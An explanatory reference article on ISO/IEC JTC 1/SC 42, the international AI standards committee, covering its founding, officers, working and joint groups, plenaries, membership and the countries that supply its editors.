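# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for artificial intelligence standards: history, structure and procedures

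## What SC 42 is and how it was founded

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence (AI) for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint technical committee through which ISO and IEC handle information technology. Its documents cover topics common to many kinds of AI, such as vocabulary, risk management and data quality. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses.

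### Members, committees and documents

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations with offices in Geneva. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers almost everything else. The members of both are national standards organisations, called "national bodies" in the Directives, the rulebook ISO and IEC share (ISO/IEC, 2026). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the national body of the United States, BSI that of the United Kingdom and SAC that of China. In a joint committee each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. Companies, ministries and laboratories have no vote of their own.

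A national body chooses its membership status separately for each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment and attend, but it has no such duties and cannot vote on the committee's own decisions. Membership of SC 42 is separate from membership of JTC 1, so a country can belong to either without the other.

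ISO and IEC created JTC 1 in 1987 as their first joint committee. At its thirtieth anniversary, it had 3,062 published standards, on subjects from character sets to video compression, and experts from 33 countries (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2017). JTC 1 divides this work among subcommittees. Each has its own members and projects, but JTC 1 sets its title and scope, approves its chair and chooses the national body that runs its secretariat, which handles administration.

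SC 42 publishes three kinds of document. International Standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, have the highest status. A Technical Specification covers material that is not yet ready for a standard and may become one later. The experts writing the TS 22440 series, on functional safety and AI, already include a possible conversion in their long-range plans, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). A Technical Report, such as TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns, only provides information. It contains no requirements, so a supplier's claim to conform to one is meaningless.

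### The decision in Vladivostok

JTC 1 had dealt with AI long before 2017, though only as a matter of words. In 1995 it published ISO/IEC 2382-28, a part of its information technology vocabulary that defined the basic concepts of AI and of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Further parts covered machine learning and neural networks, and in 2015 JTC 1 merged them all into a single vocabulary, ISO/IEC 2382:2015. (It has since changed its mind about the single volume: in November 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) approved a revision that will split the vocabulary into 22 parts.)

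JTC 1 made the case for going further in a form that its secretariat completed in October 2017 and that IEC (2017) circulated for approval. It argued that the number of products and services using AI effectively had grown over the previous ten years, thanks to large amounts of data and computing power. Governments and regulators had begun to take an interest, and new regulation was possible. JTC 1 said standards would help people communicate about AI and address "the interests and concerns of governments and society".

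The preparatory work for this was modest. JTC 1's emerging-technology group, JETI, had made what the form calls an initial investigation, gathering examples of national strategies, industry collaboration and open-source activity, and describing some applications, including autonomous vehicles. The form has a single sentence on possible rivals, which states that JTC 1 knew of nothing under development that would overlap. At the same meeting, JTC 1 set up a working group, which is smaller and ranks below a subcommittee, for 3D printing and scanning, a subject that one of its study groups had examined for a year. The difference suggests that demand from the members counted for more than the depth of the study.

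That meeting was JTC 1's 32nd plenary, the full assembly of its national bodies, held in Vladivostok on 2–6 October 2017. Resolution 12, which established SC 42, passed unanimously. The rules required only approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting, at least five members willing to take an active part, and a national body ready to run the secretariat. IEC's form lists eighteen approving national bodies: nine from Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany, France, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia), five from Asia (China, Japan, Korea, India and Singapore), and those of the United States, Canada, South Africa and Australia. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2017) records that Indonesia and the Netherlands were also present, but they are not listed among the approvers.

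Resolution 12 gave SC 42 a two-part scope that has not changed since. SC 42 is to be the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's standardization programme on AI, and to give guidance to the JTC 1, IEC and ISO committees that develop AI applications. JTC 1 let SC 42 design its own structure but recommended four topics: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. It gave the secretariat to the United States, through ANSI, and appointed Wael William Diab, also of the United States, as chair. Two proposals for AI standards were already out for ballot in JTC 1, and the resolution assigned them to SC 42 if they passed. They almost certainly became ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for systems that use machine learning.

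China offered to host the first meeting, which was held in Beijing. It also expressed interest in a vice-chair's post under ISO's "twinning" process, in which an experienced national body shares the running of a committee with a less experienced one. No one seems to have been appointed to that post, since ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists no vice-chair among SC 42's present and past officers. China did obtain the leadership of the study group on computational approaches, and then of the working group that took over its subject.

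### Why ratification took until May 2018

When JTC 1 votes to create a subcommittee, the management boards of its two parent organisations must ratify the decision. These are ISO's Technical Management Board (TMB) and IEC's Standardization Management Board (SMB). The IEC ballot was to close on 17 November 2017, and IEC approved the proposal with all four topics. ISO's board also approved it, but its Resolution 125/2017 excluded societal concerns from the programme of work, so for several months the two organisations had approved different versions of the committee.

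SC 42 took up the matter at its inaugural meeting, held in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, before its ratification was complete. Its members conceded that "societal concerns" is a very broad term that covers matters both inside and outside the remit of JTC 1. This was probably what had troubled the board, whose task includes keeping committees within their fields. The members adopted a paper explaining how they understood the term, asked for the exclusion to be lifted, and had the JTC 1 secretariat forward the request to the TMB. JTC 1 endorsed the request, and the TMB agreed to it in its Resolution 53/2018. IEC did not need to change its approval, which had always covered societal concerns.

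At their second meeting, in October 2018, the members decided to handle societal concerns through projects in the groups on trustworthiness and on use cases rather than create a separate group. In April 2019 they approved the project that became TR 24368.

At Vladivostok in October 2017, JTC 1 had also resolved to transfer the programme of its big data working group, WG 9, to SC 42. The Beijing meeting endorsed the transfer, the JTC 1 secretary carried it out on 7 May 2018 after consulting the secretary of the TMB, and JTC 1 disbanded WG 9. SC 42 inherited drafts that were much further along than anything it had started itself. By October 2018 the big data vocabulary, ISO/IEC 20546, was on its way to a final vote, while the AI terminology standard had just reached its first working draft.

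This sequence explains why sources disagree about the committee's age. ISO's committee page gives 2017 as the creation date, and ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization*, published in December 2022, dates the formation to five years earlier. According to SC 42's own business plan, the two boards completed its establishment in May 2018. JTC 1 decided to create the committee in 2017, and that decision took full legal effect within ISO and IEC in 2018.

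### A "systems integration entity"

Resolution 12 describes SC 42 as a "systems integration entity", a term from JTC 1's internal guidelines. The term reflects the view that some technologies are part of so many products that no committee can standardise them alone. JTC 1 had created a subcommittee on the Internet of Things the year before, and in Vladivostok it assigned the same approach to both subcommittees, citing the interdependence of its technical work. SC 42 therefore writes its own standards and helps other committees, such as those responsible for medical software or banking, apply them, so that they do not each invent their own definition of AI or method of assessing risk.

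The second job gives SC 42 no authority over other committees, which can decline its guidance. When a subject concerns several technical committees, the management boards assign responsibility for it. Much therefore depends on negotiation. In October 2018, for example, SC 42 considered a proposal for a joint project on the governance of AI with SC 40, JTC 1's subcommittee for IT service management and governance. SC 42 agreed on condition that it would have the administrative lead. It got the lead, and the joint group finished its standard, ISO/IEC 38507, in 2022. Such arrangements have multiplied, and SC 42 now has more joint working groups than working groups of its own.

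### What the chair, the committee manager and the secretariat can decide

The rules on officers changed on 5 October 2026, when a single edition of the Directives came into force and replaced the supplement of special rules for JTC 1, among other texts. ISO (2026) had announced the new edition in a circular that May.

Under these rules the secretariat is a national body, in this case ANSI, and the committee manager is the person it appoints to do the work. ANSI appointed Heather Benko at the outset, and JTC 1 still listed Benko in the post in November 2024. The secretariat prepares and circulates drafts, sets meeting agendas, publishes decisions within 48 hours and minutes within four weeks, and makes sure the committee follows the Directives. It may propose cancelling a project that is badly late or lacks support, but the P-members decide whether to cancel a project, approve a draft or admit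 a new topic. The secretariat's one large discretionary power is to nominate the chair.

The chair runs the meetings, sums up the views expressed and looks for agreement. He also makes procedural decisions about drafts at two stages of their development, after national bodies have commented or voted. He cannot vote, even to break a tie, so an evenly divided question goes back for more discussion. He also may not act as his own country's delegate in the committee. He may speak for SC 42 at JTC 1's meetings but may not vote there.

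SC 42 has an American secretariat and an American chair, and ANSI also runs the secretariat of JTC 1, so a newcomer may wonder how international the leadership is. The Directives require the chair and secretariat to set aside any national position, but this is hard to police. Votes in JTC 1 provide a firmer check. ANSI's nominee for chair needs a two-thirds majority of the JTC 1 P-members voting, and JTC 1 can move the secretariat to another country by simple majority if the holder persistently neglects its duties. Members of SC 42 vote on their chair only if they are also P-members of JTC 1.

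A chair may serve for up to six years, with extensions of up to three years, and for no more than nine years in total. ISO's committee page lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. An older copy of the page gave the end of 2024, so the term has been extended. By the end of 2027, Diab will have served a little over ten years counting from Resolution 12, or more than nine and a half counting from the ratification in May 2018. Both exceed the nine-year limit. The dates fit the limit if ISO counts from January 2019, which would give one full term of six years and one extension of three, but ISO publishes only the end date. ISO may also have made an exception, as it did in the spring of 2017 when it reappointed two subcommittee chairs beyond the limit, each for a short final term (ISO, 2017). In any of these cases, Diab could not stay past 2027 without special permission.

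JTC 1 had not named a successor to SC 42's chair by its May 2026 plenary. At that meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) appointed chairs-elect, who learn the job before taking over, for SC 7 and SC 34. Both become chair in January 2027. SC 42's change of chair is due a year later. Under the rules, ISO asks ANSI about its intentions twelve months before the term ends, and a chair-elect can start no more than a year before becoming chair, so the lack of a named successor is no sign of trouble. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) also introduced a requirement in May 2025 that each subcommittee file a succession plan every November. Another JTC 1 plenary, for which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2 (2026) was preparing its business plan in June, was due in November 2026, and its resolutions are the first place to look for a nomination.

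The next chair need not be American, as the new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. They also let a committee appoint vice-chairs with real duties for up to nine years in total, though a vice-chair would have no right to become the next chair. This would open the post of vice-chair, in which China expressed interest in 2017, but only if the chair and the committee manager propose a candidate and two-thirds of the P-members voting agree.

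## Which group handles which subject

SC 42 drafts its documents in five working groups of its own and six joint working groups shared with other committees. The groups' titles are a good first guide to which subjects each one handles, but they are less helpful for newer subjects such as generative AI, which several groups handle.

### The five working groups

At its first meeting, in April 2018, SC 42 created only one working group, WG 1. It also set up three study groups, which explored a subject but drafted no standards: SG 1 on computational approaches, SG 2 on trustworthiness and SG 3 on use cases. In October 2018 it turned SG 2 into WG 3 and SG 3 into WG 4. The convenors stayed on, and the new groups took over the questions that the study groups had left open, according to Diab's slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). SG 1 became WG 5 in April 2019. SC 42 created WG 2 without a prior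 study group, in October 2018, to handle the big data projects that the committee had inherited from JTC 1.

WG 1, on foundational standards, handles terminology, general frameworks and management systems. It is responsible for ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. It also covers audits of these systems and assessments of how an AI system may affect people (ISO/IEC 42005). WG 1 had five definitions of "artificial intelligence" until April 2019, when it replaced them with a single new one, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a history of the committee's meetings. The convenor is Marta Janczarski of Ireland, who took over from Paul Cotton of Canada at the start of 2025.

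WG 2 deals with data. Its first projects included the big data vocabulary, ISO/IEC 20546, and its main work since then has been the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. In April 2020 SC 42 changed the group's title from "Big data" to "Data" and extended its remit to all data used in AI, big data and analytics. The committee's history gives no reason, but the change seems to reflect a shift towards data quality, which matters in small data sets as well as large ones. More than a year before the change, Diab had described the foundational work on big data as maturing. In October 2019 SC 42 asked WG 2 to study whether an existing data quality model, ISO 25012, could be extended to AI, and at the April 2020 meeting it agreed to ballot three proposals on data quality for machine learning. The United States has always supplied the convenor, first Wo Chang and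 now David Boyd.

WG 3 handles trustworthiness, which covers risk management, bias, robustness, explainability, human oversight and ethics. The group wrote ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, and TR 24027, on bias. By October 2024 it had ten publications, nearly a third of SC 42's total. David Filip of Ireland led the study group on trustworthiness and has led WG 3 since it began. His current term runs to the end of 2027.

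WG 4 covers use cases and applications. A use case is a short description of how someone uses AI, or plans to, for a particular purpose. The second edition of the group's best-known document, TR 24030, contains more than 185 of them. SC 42 uses the collection to check that its general standards suit many industries and to find subjects for new standards. WG 4 also wrote ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and studies how people and machines work in teams. Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan was the convenor until the end of 2024. Nobuhiro Hosokawa, also from Japan and previously the group's secretary, has held the post since then.

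WG 5 handles computational approaches, meaning the methods AI systems use and their performance. It wrote TR 24372, an overview of those methods, and ISO/IEC 5392, on the architecture of systems that store and use expert knowledge. More recent projects concern training efficiency and AI models that run on limited hardware. China supplies the convenor. Ning Sun, previously the group's secretary, took over that role from Tangli Liu in 2022.

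Some closely related subjects belong to different groups. WG 3 handles human oversight, while WG 4 handles human-machine teaming, an overlap that the *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) lists among the main coordination problems. Work on generative AI is spread across more groups. WG 1 is amending the terminology standard to cover it, and WG 3 prepared a proposal on its risks. WG 4 recommended a project on the quality of its output, which SC 42 then earmarked for WG 2. When it is unclear which group has a project, the best guide is the plenary resolution that launched it, which normally names the group.

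AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human direction, have no dedicated group or project. In the summer of 2026, SC 42 was dealing with them mainly by extending existing standards such as ISO/IEC 22989, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of USNC Current, the magazine of the US national committee of IEC. In 2025, WG 2 planned to start work on data management for agents within 12 months, and WG 4 planned to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months.

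### The joint groups

When SC 42 shares a subject equally with another committee, the two can set up a joint working group. Both send experts, and each usually names a convenor. The table is based on the business plan that SC 42 submitted to JTC 1 in September 2025, and its dates come from earlier SC 42 resolutions.

| Group | Partner | Subject | Convenors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JWG 1 | SC 40, IT service management and governance | Governance of AI | Janna Lingenfelder (Germany) and Gyeung-Min Kim (Korea) in 2019 | Confirmed November 2018, disbanded April 2022 |
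| JWG 2 | SC 7, software and systems engineering | Testing of AI systems | Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid (both United Kingdom) | Active, with a remit now wider than testing |
| JWG 3 | ISO/TC 215, health informatics | AI in health informatics | Shusaku Tsumoto (Japan) for SC 42 | Active, confirmed 2022 |
| JWG 4 | IEC SC 65A, system aspects of industrial control | Functional safety | Riccardo Mariani (Italy) for SC 42 | Active, confirmed 2023 |
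| JWG 5 | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology | Natural language processing | Lauriane Aufrant (France) and Avashlin Moodley (South Africa) | Active, confirmed 2024 |
| JWG 6 | ISO CASCO, conformity assessment | Schemes for assessing AI systems | Martina Paul (Switzerland) and Graeme Drake (Australia) | Active, approved by SC 42 in October 2024 |
| JWG 7 | ISO/TC 68, financial services | AI in finance | Aditya Mohan (Ireland) and Jim Northey (United States) | Active, new in the 2025 plan |
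| Joint advisory group | SC 39, sustainability, IT and data centres | AI and sustainability | Harm Ellens (Australia) for SC 42 | Active, approved by SC 42 in April 2024 |

Several of these subjects started in SC 42's own groups. One example is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. WG 3 is responsible for TR 5469, a Technical Report on the subject that it began in 2020. A year later SC 42 invited SC 65A, which has long experience of industrial safety systems, to comment. In 2023 the two committees set up JWG 4 to write the report's successor, the TS 22440 series, which contains the requirements.

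Conformity assessment, which includes testing and certification, is also divided between groups. WG 1 handles certification of an organisation's management system, and JWG 6 is writing guidance for people who design schemes to assess AI systems (ISO/IEC 42007).

Sources disagree about which committee administers JWG 3. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 claimed the role in the 2025 plan. An ISO committee page copied in June 2026 lists the group as ISO/TC 215/JWG 3, "under the responsibility of another committee". The ISO page is more reliable because it is more recent and the plan contains other errors, including "TC 205" for TC 215. But SC 42 launches ballots and sets deadlines for documents that JWG 3 drafts. TC 215 probably administers the group, with these projects in SC 42's programme. Someone who wants to join JWG 3 should start with TC 215, and someone looking for its ISO/IEC documents should start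 with SC 42.

The list seems to have changed little since September 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1's published highlights of its May 2026 plenary mention no new SC 42 group. They do mention that SC 39 plans a Technical Report on resource-efficient software with experts from SC 7 and SC 42, which shows that committees can work together without a joint group. The convenors of WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4, and SC 42's convenor of JWG 2, have terms until the end of 2027. For the other posts, it is worth checking who holds them before writing to anyone.

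### Security, and the looser forms of cooperation

SC 27, JTC 1's subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, develops most standards on the security and privacy of AI. Newcomers are more likely to go to the wrong committee for security than for any other subject. SC 42 works with SC 27 through an enhanced liaison supported by an ad hoc group (AHG 4), rather than through a joint working group.

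An ordinary liaison lets a committee read and comment on another committee's documents, but not vote. This access is not always mutual. ISO's page lists more than 70 committees that can read SC 42's documents and fewer than 60 whose documents SC 42 can read. For example, SC 42 can read the dentistry committee's documents, but that committee is not listed among those that can read SC 42's.

An enhanced liaison lets two committees work more closely, while each project stays with one committee. In October 2019 SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to work with SC 27, and it has renewed the group repeatedly. The group helps prepare SC 42's responses to SC 27 and had its own session at the October 2024 plenary. SC 27 still runs its own drafts, and its members decide on them. In his notes on a possible project with SC 40, Filip treats an enhanced liaison and a joint working group as alternatives, but a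 committee can have both with the same partner. In April 2024 SC 42 approved an enhanced liaison with ISO/TC 215, its partner in the joint working group JWG 3.

SC 42's work overlaps somewhat with SC 27's on privacy. WG 2 has worked on guidance for removing information that identifies people from training data, so a reader interested in privacy may need to follow both committees.

Advisory groups study a subject and recommend projects, but they don't draft standards. The joint advisory group with SC 39 is responsible for mapping possible work on the use of AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI itself. WG 4 had already addressed the environmental side in TR 20226, so questions about that report go to WG 4, while proposals for new work go to the advisory group. Earlier advisory groups did preparatory work for ISO/IEC 42001, studied AI systems engineering and worked on a roadmap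 for AI standards.

An ad hoc group has a narrower task and is usually short-lived. SC 42 has used such groups for outreach, cooperation with JTC 1's cloud computing subcommittee (SC 38), improvements to how it resolves comments (AHG 6), relations with the European committee JTC 21 (AHG 7) and terminology (AHG 9). AHG 9 ended in the usual way, by making recommendations. In October 2024 SC 42 gave them to WG 1 to carry out.

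### The dispute over testing machine learning

A committee can start a project that rivals the work of its own joint working group. In 2024 SC 7 proposed ISO/IEC 29119-16, on testing machine learning systems, to JTC 1 as a new part of SC 7's software testing series. JWG 2, which SC 7 leads together with SC 42, was already drafting Part 11 of that series, on testing AI systems.

SC 42 could not reject the proposal because the decision lay with JTC 1. At its April 2024 plenary in Seoul, it told its chair and committee manager what position to take at JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records concern about "significant overlap" and a preference that Part 16 not go ahead. If Part 11 had gaps, SC 42 wanted SC 7 to fill them by contributing to JWG 2. If JTC 1 approved Part 16 anyway, SC 42 wanted JWG 2 to write it and would then support having SC 7 maintain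 it after publication, the same arrangement JTC 1 had already agreed to for Part 11. The members of SC 42 adopted this position unanimously. They seem to have cared more about having one group draft the tests than about which committee would maintain the document.

JTC 1's decision about Part 16 is unclear, but the subject moved to a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, *Testing of AI*, which SC 42 agreed to create in October 2024 on JWG 2's recommendation. Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, replaced the draft of 29119-11, and Part 3, on verification and validation, replaced another JWG 2 draft, TS 17847. By September 2025 JWG 2 was planning further parts on testing machine learning systems, one for systems that keep learning in use and one for those that do not.

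This is close to SC 42's fallback position because machine learning has its own parts, which JWG 2 is to write. SC 7 still shares in the work through the joint group, but the series no longer carries the number of SC 7's testing standards. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, reported after the October 2025 plenary that two parts had reached the publication stage.

The plan for the rest of the series can still change. In April 2026 Singapore proposed Part 8 as a standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). JWG 2 had provisionally assigned that number to machine learning systems that keep learning. Citations of planned parts are therefore clearer if they give the title as well as the number.

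### A plenary week

SC 42 holds its plenaries in spring and autumn. The sixteenth took place in Sydney on 20–24 October 2025, according to Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC JTC1/SC42 Artificial Intelligence*, and the seventeenth in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026. Planned hosts often change. The committee's 2024 history, for example, lists Italy for April 2026 and Sydney for October 2026. About 250 people attend a typical plenary, half of them online. The week may also include a public event. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) describes one on AI testing in Singapore that drew more than 250 people.

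SC 42's timetable for its meeting in Versailles on 7–11 October 2024 shows how a meeting week is organised. The opening plenary ran from 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Monday and assigned incoming matters to the groups, which met from Tuesday to Thursday, mostly in parallel. The timetable listed nine working groups and joint working groups, the advisory group on sustainability and two ad hoc groups, so a delegation of two or three people had to choose which sessions to attend. WG 1 spent most of Tuesday on amendments to its two basic standards, and JWG 3 had time set aside to join WG 4's discussions of human-machine teaming. The closing plenary began at 1 p.m. on Friday.

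These three days are a small part of the work. WG 3 alone had held 41 online meetings since the April plenary, most of them about a single document. In plenary week a group must also decide what to ask of the full committee. Filip arrived in Versailles expecting to recommend ballots on five new projects, but by the end of the week WG 3 had concluded that three needed more work: one on watermarks for AI, one on the governance of human oversight, and one extending the group's methods for testing neural networks to other kinds of AI. For watermarks it recommended only a liaison with ISO's committee on graphical symbols. The two projects it kept were a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems and a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application.

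Both requests went to the closing plenary on Friday, where the national bodies decide on the groups' recommendations. A drafting committee helped prepare the resolutions. Its members were the chair, the committee manager and representatives from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Philippines, France and Japan. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the reliability project, and Germany and the United Kingdom objected to the ethics template. SC 42 approved both requests anyway and instructed the committee manager to open a twelve-week ballot on whether to create each project.

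Such disagreement was unusually common that week. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) contains 34 resolutions, nine of which drew at least one objection. The April meeting had also passed 34, with a single objection. Six of the nine disputed resolutions in Versailles concerned new projects, and the United Kingdom objected to four of those. Two meetings are too few to establish a trend, but SC 42's leaders also saw the programme's growth as a problem. Their 2025 business plan lists balancing new work with existing projects as a challenge from the previous year, and reports that SC 42 had set up an ad hoc group on best practices for new proposals.

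## Who takes part, and what each kind of seat allows

Most people who work on SC 42's documents join through their country's national body, and the rest come from organisations in liaison with the committee. Both groups take part as experts, a role newcomers often confuse with that of a national delegate.

### Experts and delegates

Experts sit in working groups and write the drafts. Under the Directives they act in a personal capacity, so an expert whom BSI nominates may argue for a clause that BSI later votes against. The convenor judges whether the experts agree, since working groups do not vote. Each P-member casts one vote in the formal ballots that come later. A country's mirror committee, the national group that follows SC 42's work, usually decides how the country votes.

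The same person can fill both roles in a plenary week, first as an expert in the working groups and then as a member of a delegation at the closing plenary. As a delegate, that person has to support the national position, even if he or she argued against it in a working group earlier that week.

Work and posts often go to whoever is in the meeting and willing to take them. Javed (2024), an Indian academic, described the week of the April 2024 Seoul plenary in a report to India's mirror committee. Javed joined the sessions of JWG 5, on natural language processing, and agreed to write a contribution on transparency with a Canadian expert and a table of evaluation metrics with two Americans. When the group needed someone to represent SC 42 at ISO/TC 46, the committee on information and documentation, Javed volunteered, and SC 42 approved the appointment.

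A project editor has more influence over a text than other experts do. The editor turns the group's decisions into wording, produces each new draft and suggests how to answer comments, though the group can overrule these suggestions. The form that proposes a project normally names an editor, so the proposing country can put forward its own candidate. Convenors have broader influence because they run the meetings and judge consensus on every project in their group. SC 42 appoints them for three years and can reappoint them.

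### Joining through a national body

SC 42 recruits experts project by project. In April 2024, for example, it registered preliminary work on removing identifying information from training data and asked its committee manager to issue a call for experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). National bodies respond to such calls by nominating experts, generally from their mirror committees, and each body sets its own rules for joining.

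In India, the Bureau of Indian Standards runs the mirror committee, LITD 30, and sends delegations whose members report back to it. China's mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, holds its own "standards weeks". The second of 2025 took place in late December, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, the European standards bodies' expert posted to China. The Chinese government also follows this work closely. On 8 April 2026, twelve days before SC 42's Singapore plenary, a Chinese standards institute held a symposium on international AI standards. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) lists nine companies as participants, including Huawei and Alibaba, along with officials from three government departments.

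In the United States, the mirror committee is part of INCITS, an information technology standards body that charges member organisations an annual fee. BSI does not charge the members of its committees. Fees change, so it is best to ask before applying. For most participants, the time required is a greater burden than the fee. WG 3 met online nearly twice a week between the two plenaries of 2024, and SC 42's business plan lists "call fatigue" among the committee's problems.

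As a rule, only P-members and liaison organisations can nominate experts to a working group. An expert whose country is an O-member or not a member must therefore either persuade the national body to become a P-member or join a liaison organisation.

### Liaison organisations and the MLCommons case

Outside organisations take part in SC 42 through two kinds of liaison. Category A covers the whole committee. A Category A organisation receives SC 42's documents, attends its meetings, nominates experts to working groups and can propose new projects. Category C covers only a particular working group. SC 42 has no liaisons in Category B, which is for organisations that only want to stay informed. Liaison is meant for international bodies and membership organisations, so a company can take part only through an association or a national body.

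In January 2019 SC 42 had two Category A liaisons, the engineers' association IEEE and the Open Geospatial Consortium. By June 2026 ISO listed 25, including the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and Consumers International. The three in Category C were the European Parliament, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies.

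None of these organisations can vote, but some have shaped SC 42's work. The OECD proposed a project that SC 42 adopted, according to the 2025 business plan. It was probably the one on reporting AI incidents, a subject the OECD has also worked on.

MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, gained its Category A liaison in October 2024, at the meeting that created the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. SC 42 named five people to represent it at MLCommons, one of them provisionally. They included Kyoung-Sook Kim of Japan, who was already editing one of SC 42's data quality standards. In November 2025 MLCommons reported that Parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 42119 cited its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing methods. It was also contributing to Part 8, on what makes a good benchmark, and to ISO/IEC 42003, on implementing the management system standard.

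MLCommons was describing its own success, and users of the standard don't have to use a benchmark it cites as an example. JWG 2 had also begun both drafts, under other numbers, before the liaison existed, so the liaison may have mattered less than it seems from the dates. The citation still helps MLCommons, because buyers looking for a recognised test will find its benchmarks named in an international standard. Its work on Part 8 could matter more, because it is helping to write guidance that others may use to judge benchmarks, including its own.

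MLCommons also encourages its members to join SC 42's working groups through their national bodies. An organisation that does this can have people at meetings by two routes, and its members may also help decide how their countries vote.

### Growth in membership

In January 2019 SC 42 had 22 P-members and 11 O-members. Fourteen of the P-members were European and none was from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Argentina and Mexico were observers. ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 O-members in December 2020. By September 2025 the committee had 49 P-members and 26 O-members, about 15% more in total than a year earlier, and some observers had become P-members. ISO's page for the committee gives the current count.

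About a third of the members are developing countries, according to the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan. This share combines P-members and O-members, so it does not show how many of these countries can vote. The plan also reports more than 800 experts. Plenaries draw about 250 people, so most of the experts do not attend.

Other reports give different attendance figures. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* put attendance at the 2025 New Delhi plenary at over 350 experts from 70 countries, which would be nearly the whole membership. The trade magazine's figure may include visitors to associated public events. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts at the Sydney meeting in October 2025. Indiplomacy (2026) reported more than 250 experts in Singapore from over 35 countries, about half the number of members.

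These counts also don't show who influences decisions. At the Versailles plenary in October 2024, only 13 countries objected to or abstained from any resolution. Brazil, the only developing country among them, abstained on all six resolutions to open ballots on new projects. The other members may have agreed with everything, had no settled view, or been absent.

Membership can still be a first step to influence. Singapore, the host and proposer of April 2026, was only an observer in 2019.

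### Which countries supply the editors

Records of editors give more detail about who writes the texts. The table counts posts, so a person who edits two documents appears twice. The first column comes from the chair's January 2019 slides, and the second from the reappointments that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists for October 2020. The third combines the 27 posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 renewed in October 2024 with the eight editors it named for new work at the same meeting.

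| Country | January 2019 | October 2020 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Korea | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Germany | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ireland | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia, Austria, Sweden | 0 | 0 | 1 each |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 35 |

The lists are incomplete, and the 2020 one leaves out editors of newly approved projects, so small changes mean little, but the shift towards Asia is too large to dismiss. European countries held eight of the 11 posts in 2020 and 11 of the 35 in 2024, when India, Japan, Korea and China together held 18. No African or Latin American country appears in any column.

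The shift met some resistance. The six new projects that drew objections in Versailles all had editors from India, Korea or China, while the two that drew none had a Japanese and an American editor. The objections came from the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Germany and France. The resolutions give no reasons, and the objectors may have been concerned about the proposals' quality or overlap with other work. SC 42 approved all six requests, so the objectors were too few to stop them at that stage.

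The most basic standards have kept the same editors. Wei Wei of Germany was editing the terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in January 2019 and its amendment in October 2024. Milan Patel of the United Kingdom did the same for ISO/IEC 23053, the machine learning framework.

Convenors' posts are also unevenly spread, though not by country size. In September 2025, three of the 11 convenors whom SC 42 itself supplied to its working groups and joint groups were Irish and two were Japanese. China was the only developing country with one of these posts, though South Africa had a co-convenor through another committee. A small national body can gain a lot of influence if it has people willing to do the work for years.

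China's own figures suggest a larger role than the editors' list does. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (November 2026) reported that China had led work on 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries. 付's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the same press conference, says the 29 foundational standards are in ISO and IEC. Neither report says how many belong to SC 42.

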